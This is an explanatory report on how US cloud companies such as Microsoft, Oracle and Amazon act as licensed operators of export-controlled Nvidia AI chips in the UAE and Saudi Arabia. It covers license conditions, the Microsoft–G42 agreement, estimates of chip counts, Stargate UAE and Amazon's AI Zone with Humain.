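# US cloud companies as operators of export-controlled AI chips in other countries

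## What does it mean for a US cloud company to act as the trusted intermediary?

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, chiefly to keep them from China. The restrictions extend well beyond China because someone in a third country can send the chips on to China, or Chinese users can access them remotely. Governments in the Persian Gulf and elsewhere want these chips in large numbers. One way for Washington to approve the exports without handing the chips to a foreign state is to make an American cloud company the intermediary. Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon Web Services (AWS) receives the chips, runs them in a data center abroad and rents out their computing power.

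A US cloud company that acts as the trusted intermediary is a US operator. It runs the chips in a foreign country, and customers use them through the company, which the US government trusts somewhat more than it trusts the country. The main alternative is to sell the chips to a sovereign owner, meaning a foreign government or a company it backs that buys and holds the chips itself, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Humain in Saudi Arabia.

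### Holding a chip and renting one

An AI data center is a building full of servers, together with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. The servers carry specialized chips, many of them made by the American company Nvidia, and fast cabling joins thousands of these chips so that they can work on a single AI model. The industry usually gives the size of a site in megawatts of electricity rather than in floor space. For a sense of scale, a group of American scholars who visited the UAE in late 2024 reported in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* that a 100-megawatt site planned for Microsoft would hold the equivalent of 50,000 to 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

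A cloud service lets distant customers use a data center's computers by the hour. A customer opens an account, sends data and programs over the internet, and gets results back. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, which is called infrastructure as a service. Others only send questions to a finished AI model. In both cases, the operator uses software called a control plane to create accounts, assign machines, set permissions and cut off service.

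Whoever holds a chip can move it, resell it, take it apart and decide who logs in. A renter can do none of this, and loses access when the operator closes the account. Renting out chips is therefore much safer against smuggling than selling them. But it still gives an AI developer computing power, which is most of what the developer wants from a chip. A developer who trains a model on rented machines can generally download the result and keep it after the rental ends. As CSIS pointed out about the UAE, someone can divert the computing power while the hardware stays secure.

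Remote access means using a chip over a network without ever holding it. Some in Congress treat it as a danger in its own right. In a June 2025 letter about foreign AI data centers that use US technology, the House China Select Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Secretary to prohibit "physical or remote access" by Chinese entities or nationals. A US operator therefore has to stop chips from leaving the data center and also block customers who shouldn't have access to them.

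### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter starts from a handful of plain questions, which BIS's *Part 732* sets out. Applied to a shipment of AI chips, they run roughly like this:

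1. What is it? The exporter finds the item on BIS's control list. Chips and servers for AI above set performance levels are advanced computing items.
2. Where is it going? The control list and a chart of countries together show whether that destination needs a license.
3. Who will receive it? Some parties are off limits whatever the item.
4. What will they do with it? Some uses are off limits too.
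5. What else do they do? This one is mainly about parties with a hand in weapons proliferation.

If a license is needed, the application lists the parties abroad. The purchaser buys the goods, the ultimate consignee finally receives them, and the end user, as BIS defines it, "receives and ultimately uses" them. A freight forwarder is neither the ultimate consignee nor the end user. A cloud company that buys chips for its own data center abroad could easily be purchaser, consignee and end user at once.

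BIS then considers the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application and recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. The government has 90 days to resolve the application or refer it to the president. Some delays don't count toward the 90 days, such as time officials spend negotiating changes to an application or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

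The resulting license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and normally lasts four years. An exporter who did not request permission to resell or transfer the goods does not have it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Even a transfer within the same foreign country (an "in-country transfer" under the EAR) can need a license. But the EAR allow end users to transfer goods among themselves if the license lists each of them by name and location and no license condition forbids it.

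License conditions are detailed duties written into an individual license, and their text is usually not public. The CSIS paper gives some idea of what they contain, based on documents that G42 shared. Those conditions included inspections, computer security monitoring, record keeping, limits on dealing with parties on US restricted lists, and a duty to notify BIS of any breach.

In an ordinary export from the United States, the exporter is the licensee, and BIS holds it responsible for all the license terms except those directed at another party. In a project with many companies, for example, a condition can bind the foreign builder or landlord directly. The licensee must inform each party in writing of the conditions that apply to it. BIS can revoke a license without notice, and a license based on a false statement is void from the day it was issued. If a later rule change removes the license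 requirement for the same chips, the old conditions lapse, even for chips already shipped under them.

A bank in Riyadh that rents time on chips in Abu Dhabi uses the chips without receiving them, so it does not seem to be an end user as BIS defines the term. BIS recognized this problem in October 2023, when it asked the public what further rules it might need for cloud customers who develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities (BIS, 2023). A condition on the operator's license can cover such customers, and BIS addressed remote access in its 2026 rules.

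### Who does what in a project abroad

News reports tend to speak of "the" company behind a data center. There are usually several, and it helps to keep their roles apart.

| Role | What the party does | Example in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the chips | Nvidia |
| Exporter or licensee | Obtains the license and answers for its use | The chip maker or the cloud company |
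| Owner of the chips | Holds title to the servers | Differs from deal to deal |
| Owner of the building | Supplies the hall, power and cooling, often under a lease | Khazna, a data center developer |
| Operator | Runs the machines and the control plane | Microsoft, with its Azure cloud |
| Customer | Rents the computing power | A bank, a ministry, an AI developer |
| Host government | Issues permits, polices the site, may own some of the companies | The UAE |
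| US government | Grants the license, sets conditions, enforces them | BIS |

One firm can fill several of these roles. Nvidia (2023) told investors that it might itself seek licenses for customers, in which case the chip maker is also the licensee. A cloud company can also be its own customer. According to CSIS, Microsoft's chief executive told analysts in October 2024 that the company was turning away business from people who only wanted raw chips for training, because demand from enterprises and its own products was so high. Khazna, the landlord of a Microsoft site in the UAE, belonged to G42 (60 percent) and the state-owned telecommunications company e& (40 percent) as of 2021. The landlord is therefore also close to the host government through its owners.

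Calling a data center "US-operated" identifies who runs it but leaves most other questions open, including who owns the chips. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, described a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a collaboration between G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. That list of partners does not show who would own the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster while American companies had the exclusive right to rent their portion of it. Such a campus would be US-operated, as would one where an American company bought every chip and leased only the data hall. The two arrangements would look much the same to a customer but would differ considerably if the contract ended or the partners fell out.

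### Why the question arose in the Gulf

Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that some of its chips needed a license for certain customers in the Middle East, as Inquirer Business' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* reported. A general rule followed that October, when BIS extended its license requirement for advanced computing items, which had covered China and Macau, to most countries in three EAR country groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, Group D:4 covers those that raise missile proliferation concerns, and Group D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia named Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the countries affected, and its list of covered chips ranged from the A100 and H100 data center chips to the RTX 4090 gaming card.

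The UAE is in Group D:4. The CSIS paper quotes an Emirati official complaining about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". But the stated reason for the wider rule was diversion to China, not anything the Gulf states might do with the chips themselves. BIS also feared that Chinese companies would train their models on cloud or data servers they set up in other countries, so it required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

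BIS adopted a presumption of approval for the Gulf and other places outside Group D:5, as long as the recipient had no headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule took effect in November 2023, but the US government reportedly approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE only about a year later. The license requirement gave Washington a say over every large shipment, and with it the power to decide what kind of company would receive the chips.

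The Trump administration used that power openly in May 2025, during the president's tour of the Gulf. The US and UAE governments unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, fifty times that of the largest Microsoft site CSIS had described. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers" in the UAE and sell American-managed cloud services to neighboring countries. According to a post on X quoted in The National (2025), Washington would authorize advanced data centers in the UAE or elsewhere abroad only with operators it had approved, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS.

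In June Lutnick extended the idea to US allies in general, but reports differ on whether American operators would have to run the data centers or oversee them. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025) says the chips must be "run by" approved American operators, while MLex's *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* says American operators must "have oversight".

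The May announcement was similarly loose. Alongside Lutnick's promise, the US Department of Commerce wrote that G42 would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with" several US companies. The department reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", but did not say that the approved providers had to be American. According to reports that Just Security cited, G42 was to receive a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE could buy. If so, the promise of American operation did not mean that Americans would hold all the chips.

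### Why Washington would rather rely on an American firm

Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees" and of spreading American technology, but he did not explain why an American operator makes diversion less likely. The reason is probably that a license gives BIS most of its control before delivery, when it can revoke the license, stop a shipment, or order one already at sea to turn back. Once the servers are running in Abu Dhabi, the US government needs someone there to carry out its orders.

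An American cloud company has strong reasons to be a reliable intermediary. Its executives and many of its records are in the United States, where courts can compel testimony and documents. BIS can penalize it or bar it from exporting. Most of all, a large cloud company's home business, including sales to the US government, is worth far more to it than any one customer in the Gulf. The licensing rules also favor companies under US jurisdiction, since a licensee may transfer an export license only to a party that is under US jurisdiction and takes over the licensee's responsibilities for the shipment.

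However, the contrast between a US cloud company and a sovereign owner is one of degree. CSIS noted that G42 runs a computing cluster in California and wants many more American chips, so Washington has some leverage over it as well. And Washington's leverage over Microsoft or Oracle does not extend to the foreign territory where the data center stands. Just Security noted that a Gulf government that felt cheated could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips.

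US cloud companies also have a commercial motive. The CSIS paper reports, with some skepticism, a claim by Microsoft officials that approval of their chip exports could "lock" the UAE into American technology. An operator that wants to win a market has reasons to please its customers there, and these will sometimes conflict with policing them.

Whether a US cloud company can act as a trusted intermediary depends on three things. The first is whether it can see what its customers do with the chips and stop misuse. The second is what it is liable for, and to whom, if the chips or their computing power reach the wrong users. The third is how much the arrangement differs from selling the same chips outright to G42 or Humain when the host country supplies the land, the power, often the building and sometimes the money.

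## What did Microsoft promise in order to run Nvidia chips in the UAE?

Microsoft's data centers in the UAE are the best-documented case of a US operator abroad, but the documents containing the company's promises remain private. They are an agreement Microsoft made with G42 in April 2024 and the export licenses that followed. Microsoft has published how much computing power its licenses cover, and people familiar with one license described part of it to reporters.

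### The agreement with G42

Before the deal, G42 was an awkward partner for an American company. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, and owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) recounts that G42 announced it would cut ties with its Chinese suppliers a few weeks after the New York Times reported on them in November 2023. In early 2024, the House China Select Committee still wanted the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42.

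That April, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other core systems to Azure, so Microsoft would get much of its money back in cloud fees, as Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out. G42 also got permission to sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips, according to the New York Times's account of the negotiations, which Deccan Herald ran as *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*.

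The companies called their security terms the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading, since only the two companies are parties to it. Each gives assurances to its own government, and there was no direct agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi on the transfer of sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. Both governments were still close to the talks. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships. She said she was comfortable with the agreement but that it did not authorize the transfer of any chips or AI models. Microsoft still needed export licenses for the chips.

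Executives and officials described some of the terms in interviews that spring. Deccan Herald and Free Malaysia Today between them report that G42 agreed to:

- strip Chinese equipment out of its operations, including Huawei's telecom gear;
- ask permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries;
- refrain from using it for surveillance;
- check who its customers are, and keep Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology;
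- follow US regulations as they change;
- let Microsoft audit how it uses the technology;
- pay financial penalties if it breaks the agreement.

The last promise has some force because Microsoft can enforce it through arbitration in London. It does not have to sue G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, in the UAE's own courts, and it says it could seize G42's assets in many countries. But these remedies belong to Microsoft, and none of the published terms gives the US government its own claim against G42. The government therefore has to rely on export law and on Microsoft's willingness to penalize a cloud customer that it partly owns.

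Much less is public about what Microsoft itself promised. According to Microsoft's November 2025 summary, both companies must "meet or exceed" US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. The summary mentions auditing standards and a compliance program but does not name the auditor or say what happens if Microsoft falls short.

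The Biden administration valued the removal of Huawei most. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei. It is hard to judge from outside how completely G42 has carried out the removal. Smith said in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needs to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*, but he sits on G42's board. G42 also sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg found that a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken them over, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a later report on Microsoft's first license.

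Some in Congress were unhappy that two private companies had settled such terms between themselves. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed the text in response. Both accounts can be true, since McCaul's complaint was about the administration. The text of the agreement is still not public.

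The companies left a major issue, the export of model weights, for a second phase. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, so anyone who copies them has the model. Smith said at the time that no one could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted entry. The companies also expected to expand their joint business to other countries. They announced a project in Kenya that May, and Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt as possible markets.

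### The licenses of 2024 and 2025

The US government approved the first known license for the partnership in September 2024, for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. Axios reported the approval, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, and Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Microsoft later referred to "licenses" under the Biden administration, so there may have been others.

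The Trump administration approved more licenses in September 2025. Microsoft says it was the first company to get licenses for the UAE from that administration, and that they came with "updated and stringent" safeguards. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that Microsoft announced them in November even though President Trump had said Nvidia's most advanced chips would not go abroad. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). G42 was still waiting for its own license.

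The table groups what is known about the conditions by type. All the specifics about who may use the chips under the 2024 license come from Axios's sources. Microsoft has confirmed only the general categories.

| Kind of condition | What is public | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The licenses of both years set requirements. Their content is secret. | Microsoft; Smith, in Semafor |
| Physical security | The 2025 licenses set requirements. Their content is secret. | Smith, in Semafor |
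| Access to the facility (2024) | Microsoft must keep out personnel from Group D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. The bar covers people physically in China, the Chinese government and staff of any organization headquartered in China. | Two unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Access by sanctioned people (2024) | Microsoft must keep out individuals under US Treasury sanctions. | One unnamed source, in Axios |
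| Customer limits (2024) | No one may use the facility or its chips to train models for people from Group D:5 countries. | Two unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Reporting | No public account describes a reporting duty in Microsoft's licenses. | – |

Microsoft's licenses probably include a reporting duty. The license conditions that G42 shared with CSIS included one, and it would be odd for BIS to require nothing similar of Microsoft, but this is a guess. Even less is known about the 2025 conditions. No one has reported whether the 2024 customer limits carried over, or what "updated" means.

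The wording Axios reported is somewhat ambiguous, but the bar on "access to the facility" very likely covers logging in over a network as well as entering the building. It extends to people physically in China, who could only reach the Abu Dhabi facility remotely.

The training ban, as reported, would not stop a Chinese company from sending questions to a finished model that runs on the chips. The access rule might prevent this, if it covers remote users.

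It is also unclear whether a person "from" a Group D:5 country means a citizen, a resident or an employee of a company based there. The difference matters in the Gulf because the group includes Iran and Lebanon, which both have large communities in the UAE. Microsoft says its team of almost 1,000 people there represents 40 nationalities. A citizenship rule would require the company to screen its engineers as well as its customers.

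### How many chips the licenses cover

Microsoft gives its totals in A100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip from 2020, so one newer chip counts as several A100s. Microsoft says the Biden-era licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The licenses of September 2025 allow the equivalent of 60,400 more, in Nvidia's much newer GB300s, for a total of 81,900.

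Some news reports gave the larger figure as the number of physical chips, but the true number is far smaller. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* described the licenses as covering "60,400 units" of GB300 chips.

Microsoft has not published its conversion factor, but Nvidia's performance figures allow an estimate. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models, and each graphics processor in a GB300 system at about 2,500 trillion.

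- 2,500 ÷ 312 ≈ 8 A100-equivalents per processor
- 60,400 ÷ 8 ≈ 7,550 processors

The US government instead measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the EAR defines as the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The GB300 processor gets its highest result in 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

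- 60,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 12 A100-equivalents per processor
- 60,400 ÷ 12 ≈ 5,030 processors

So the 2025 licenses cover between 5,000 and 7,600 processors. The lower figure seems slightly more likely for a number that comes from an export license, but this is a guess. Nvidia uses "GB300" for a module that holds two of these processors, so a count of modules would be half as large. If Microsoft had permission for 60,400 physical processors, their combined power would equal at least 480,000 A100s. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, which speaks for the emirate's government, gave the combined total as "over 80,000 A100-class chips", which fits only the smaller number of processors.

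One can put limits on the earlier batch in the same way. An H100 or H200 is worth about 3.2 A100s, so 21,500 A100-equivalents could be anything from about 6,800 chips, if all were the newer types, to 21,500, if all were A100s. The batch of 2025 may therefore contain fewer physical chips than the one before it, although it has 2.8 times the computing power. (Semafor wrote that the new chips nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. If Microsoft keeps the old ones running, the total nearly quadruples.)

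These quantities are small compared with the Gulf's plans. All of Microsoft's licensed computing power in the UAE is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, roughly half of what the CSIS scholars expected a single 100-megawatt Microsoft site to hold. The 2025 batch is between 1 and 2 percent of the 500,000 chips a year reportedly planned for the UAE. Washington's treatment of Microsoft, which asked for thousands of chips, may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a US operator that asks for hundreds of thousands.

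### Where the money goes and who owns the buildings

Microsoft puts its total spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion of that by the end of 2025: $1.5 billion on its stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion in capital spending on data centers, and more than $1.2 billion on local operations and the cost of goods sold. The remaining $7.9 billion, for 2026 to 2029, includes more than $5.5 billion in further capital spending. About two thirds of the total therefore goes to data centers and their equipment.

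Microsoft has not published who owns the data centers it uses in the UAE or the servers in them. Smith told Reuters that the new chips would go into Microsoft's own data centers, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. But Microsoft rents at least one site from Khazna, G42's data center developer. Microsoft's UAE manager said the company was working with Khazna to add 200 megawatts of capacity by 2026 for government and private clients, according to the news site Nukta. Microsoft most likely owns the servers and leases at least part of the space.

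If so, G42 is Microsoft's landlord, customer and reseller, as well as the company Microsoft has to audit. Microsoft has not repeated this arrangement elsewhere in the Gulf. It works with Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qai, a Qatari state-backed AI company, but Smith said in September 2026 that Microsoft did not plan capital investments in either, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026).

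### Who uses the chips

Microsoft says it uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, along with applications such as its Copilot assistant. This suggests that some of the most valuable American model weights are now on servers in the UAE. In May 2024, exporting weights was still left for a later phase, with no firm timeline. Microsoft may see a difference between keeping the weights on machines it runs and handing them to G42. It has not said publicly how it protects them, or whether it built the vault that Smith described.

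The named customers are mostly large Emirati institutions. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's biggest, agreed to move its data center and computing work to Azure. M42, a G42 health company, works with Microsoft on a platform that gives researchers access to anonymized data from the national genome program, which had sequenced more than 500,000 genomes by April 2024. Jais, G42's Arabic language model, is available through Azure, although Axios reported that G42 was training it in the United States, in data centers G42 used with the chipmaker Cerebras. These examples don't show which Azure customers in the UAE use the licensed AI chips, and Microsoft has not published a list.

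Gulf News' *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth* reports that the new systems will support large-scale model training as well as high-security work for the public and private sectors. The 2024 license reportedly restricts training more closely than any other use, so it matters who the training customers are.

Some of these customers reach Azure through G42. First Abu Dhabi Bank uses a platform from Core42, a G42 subsidiary, which runs on Azure and adds controls to keep data within Emirati rules. Microsoft runs the machines, but a G42 company may know much more about who is using them. The assurance agreement therefore requires G42 to check its own customers and gives Microsoft the right to audit G42. This leaves G42 with some of the work of keeping Chinese users out, even though Washington wanted an American intermediary partly because it did not fully trust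 G42.

### What Microsoft had installed by late 2026

In November 2025, Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. The GB300s had not yet shipped, but Smith expected them to ship within months. Microsoft has not published a count of its installed chips in the country since then.

War with Iran broke out on February 28, 2026. Drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE early in the conflict, and some companies paused investment decisions in the region. Smith said in September that Microsoft was keeping all its earlier investment plans and adding to them. The company now planned to spend more than $10 billion through 2030 across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only about $2 billion of this was new, since the $7.9 billion for the UAE was already part of the 2025 plan.

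Smith gave no breakdown by country or project, citing security as one reason. That concern is understandable now that data centers have become targets, but without a breakdown, outsiders cannot check how many chips have arrived. Constantin noted that Microsoft gave no update on the 200 megawatts it planned to use at a G42 campus in Abu Dhabi.

If Smith's schedule held, most or all of the GB300s should have been running by late 2026, bringing the total to about 81,900 A100-equivalents. Delays could have kept the total closer to 21,500, and further approvals could have raised it, especially since BIS issued a new rule on the UAE in July 2026.

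## Who owns and who runs the chips in the Oracle, Amazon and other deals?

Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE is fairly simple: the company holds the licenses, probably owns the servers, and runs its own cloud on them. Other deals that people call US-operated look quite different. Amazon plans to run machines inside a building that belongs to a Saudi state company. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate a cluster that G42 is building. Four questions help to sort these deals:

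- Who owns the chips? The owner has the best claim to them when a contract ends or the partners fall out.
- Who owns the building? The landlord controls the doors, the power and the cooling.
- Who runs the control plane? That company can open a customer's account and close it.
- Who may sell the capacity? The seller finds the customers and usually knows the most about them.

Companies often announce who will operate a new site but rarely say who will own the chips, so for most of the deals below we can only guess who owns them.

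### Stargate UAE

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building very large data centers, which it began in the United States with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate UAE, the program's first project abroad, is a 1-gigawatt cluster on the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes it as a partnership between G42 and five foreign companies, including OpenAI and Oracle.

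Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* gives the clearest account of each company's role. It says the cluster will be "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle", with Cisco contributing security products. G42 said the same and added that it would pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project the first international deployment of the company's "AI infrastructure platform" and lists its partners, but does not name any of them as the operator.

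The Abu Dhabi data center is unusual in having two operators, Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle rents out machines, while OpenAI mainly builds AI models and needs machines to run them. Most likely Oracle will run the servers and the control plane, and OpenAI will be the main tenant. That would match OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle reportedly buys the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. None of the partners has confirmed that Abu Dhabi works the same way.

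If it does, Oracle owns the chips. But some evidence suggests that G42 owns them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote in its account of the May 2025 deal that large American cloud companies would also use G42's processors. The US government later authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

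G42's chips probably could not fill even the cluster's 200-megawatt first stage. A GB300 rack holds 72 processors and draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per processor. Cooling and other overheads might bring that to 2.5 kilowatts.

- 200 megawatts ÷ 2 to 2.5 kilowatts ≈ 80,000 to 100,000 processors
- 35,000 processors × 2 to 2.5 kilowatts ≈ 70 to 90 megawatts

G42's approval therefore covers less than half of the first stage, or most but not all of it if "chips" in the approval means modules with two processors each. To fill the 200 megawatts with GB300s, either G42 needs further approvals or an American company has to bring its own chips. A mixture of owners in one cluster seems quite possible.

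The customers are a little clearer. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI named government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation as sectors that would use its tools. It also said that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site. It is still unclear who may sell the capacity. An Emirati ministry could buy from Oracle, from OpenAI, or from G42 as a reseller, and each seller would do its own customer checks.

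#### What was running by late 2026

Probably none of the Abu Dhabi campus was running by mid-November 2026, or at least the partners had not publicly confirmed that any of it was. Construction began in 2025, and the partners have always given 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. A September 2026 Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), reported the same date, as did EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* in late October. On November 17 a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), described the first stage as "supposed to be live this year". A December start would only just meet the schedule.

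The rest of the campus is much less certain. In May 2025 the partners had not finalized anything beyond the first 200 megawatts. In the later war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

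Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one large site. The first phase, a $30 billion project, should go ahead with some added protection against air attacks. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review.

Spreading the campus over a network of sites would make it harder to say who operates it. The promise that OpenAI and Oracle would be the operators covered Stargate UAE, a fifth of the planned 5 gigawatts. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE seems unlikely to give an American company the control plane for its military data without special terms, though Microsoft and others host sensitive government data elsewhere.

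### The framework of May 2025

Stargate UAE falls under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a political agreement between the two governments. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* briefly summarizes it. The United States will facilitate closer technology cooperation, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center that meets "robust US security standards". The two governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. They also promised to form a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor these commitments.

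In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI described the project as a pair of investments, one in Abu Dhabi and one in the United States.

The published statements contain no chip numbers. If the press reports of 500,000 chips a year were right, G42's fifth would be 100,000 chips, and American companies would get the other 400,000. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, 500,000 GB300 processors need 1 to 1.25 gigawatts, so the full quota would fill the 5-gigawatt campus in four or five years. The reported number is therefore at least consistent with the announced size of the campus.

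G42's one-fifth share describes who gets the chips, who may differ from who uses them. If SemiAnalysis is right that American cloud companies will also use G42's processors, part of G42's fifth will serve American customers. An Emirati bank that rents computing time from Microsoft or Oracle uses chips from the American four fifths.

It is also unclear whether G42 may run its own fifth. Lutnick's condition for authorizing data centers in the UAE was that they "operate with" government-approved operators and cloud providers. On a strict reading, approved companies would have to run G42's data centers too. A looser reading would let G42 run its own machines as long as it had an approved American partner in the project.

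David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily deal with diversion to China, since AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", The National reported. He had a point about stolen servers, which are large and easy to count. But a Chinese company could also rent servers without moving them, so it matters a great deal who runs the control plane and who signs up the customers.

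Washington started with the strict approach. The first approvals under the framework, which became known in October 2025, were only for American-operated sites and may have included Microsoft's licenses from that September. G42 had to wait until November, when the Commerce Department authorized both it and Humain to buy chips.

### Amazon's machines in a Saudi building

The Saudi deal of May 2025 was different from the start. SemiAnalysis wrote that it rested on separate commercial commitments, such as Oracle's plan to spend $14 billion in the kingdom over ten years. Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, was to buy large numbers of chips itself, beginning with an order for 18,000 GB300s.

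Amazon's deal with Humain began that same month, when Amazon announced that the two companies planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". In November, Amazon (2025) said the zone would be in Riyadh and have up to 150,000 AI chips. Some would be Nvidia GB300s and others would be Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself.

AWS and Humain planned to "provide, deploy and manage" the accelerators together, which left open which company would own the chips and which would run them. Amazon was more specific in early December, saying that AWS was building the zone with its own dedicated infrastructure inside a data center that Humain had built for the purpose. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called it "the AI factory AWS is building in our new AI Zone".

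AI Factories are a product that Amazon launched at the same time. The customer supplies a data center, which it may own or lease, and the electricity. AWS installs the chips, networks and storage and runs them. The published terms for this product, from AWS, divide control in an unusual way:

- Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure and services.
- The customer's administrator decides which AWS accounts may use the site.
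- Users log in through an ordinary AWS region (a group of data centers that AWS runs as one unit), which AWS calls the site's parent region.
- The site serves only the customer or a "trusted community" that the customer designates.

If Humain's contract follows these terms, Humain chooses who can use the AI Zone and AWS runs everything they use. Every user still needs an AWS account, so AWS can screen customers that Humain has accepted. That makes the AI Zone US-operated in a fairly strong sense, although it is in a state-owned building. But Humain's contract may well differ from the standard product. Amin spoke in November of a "groundbreaking commercial model" but did not explain it.

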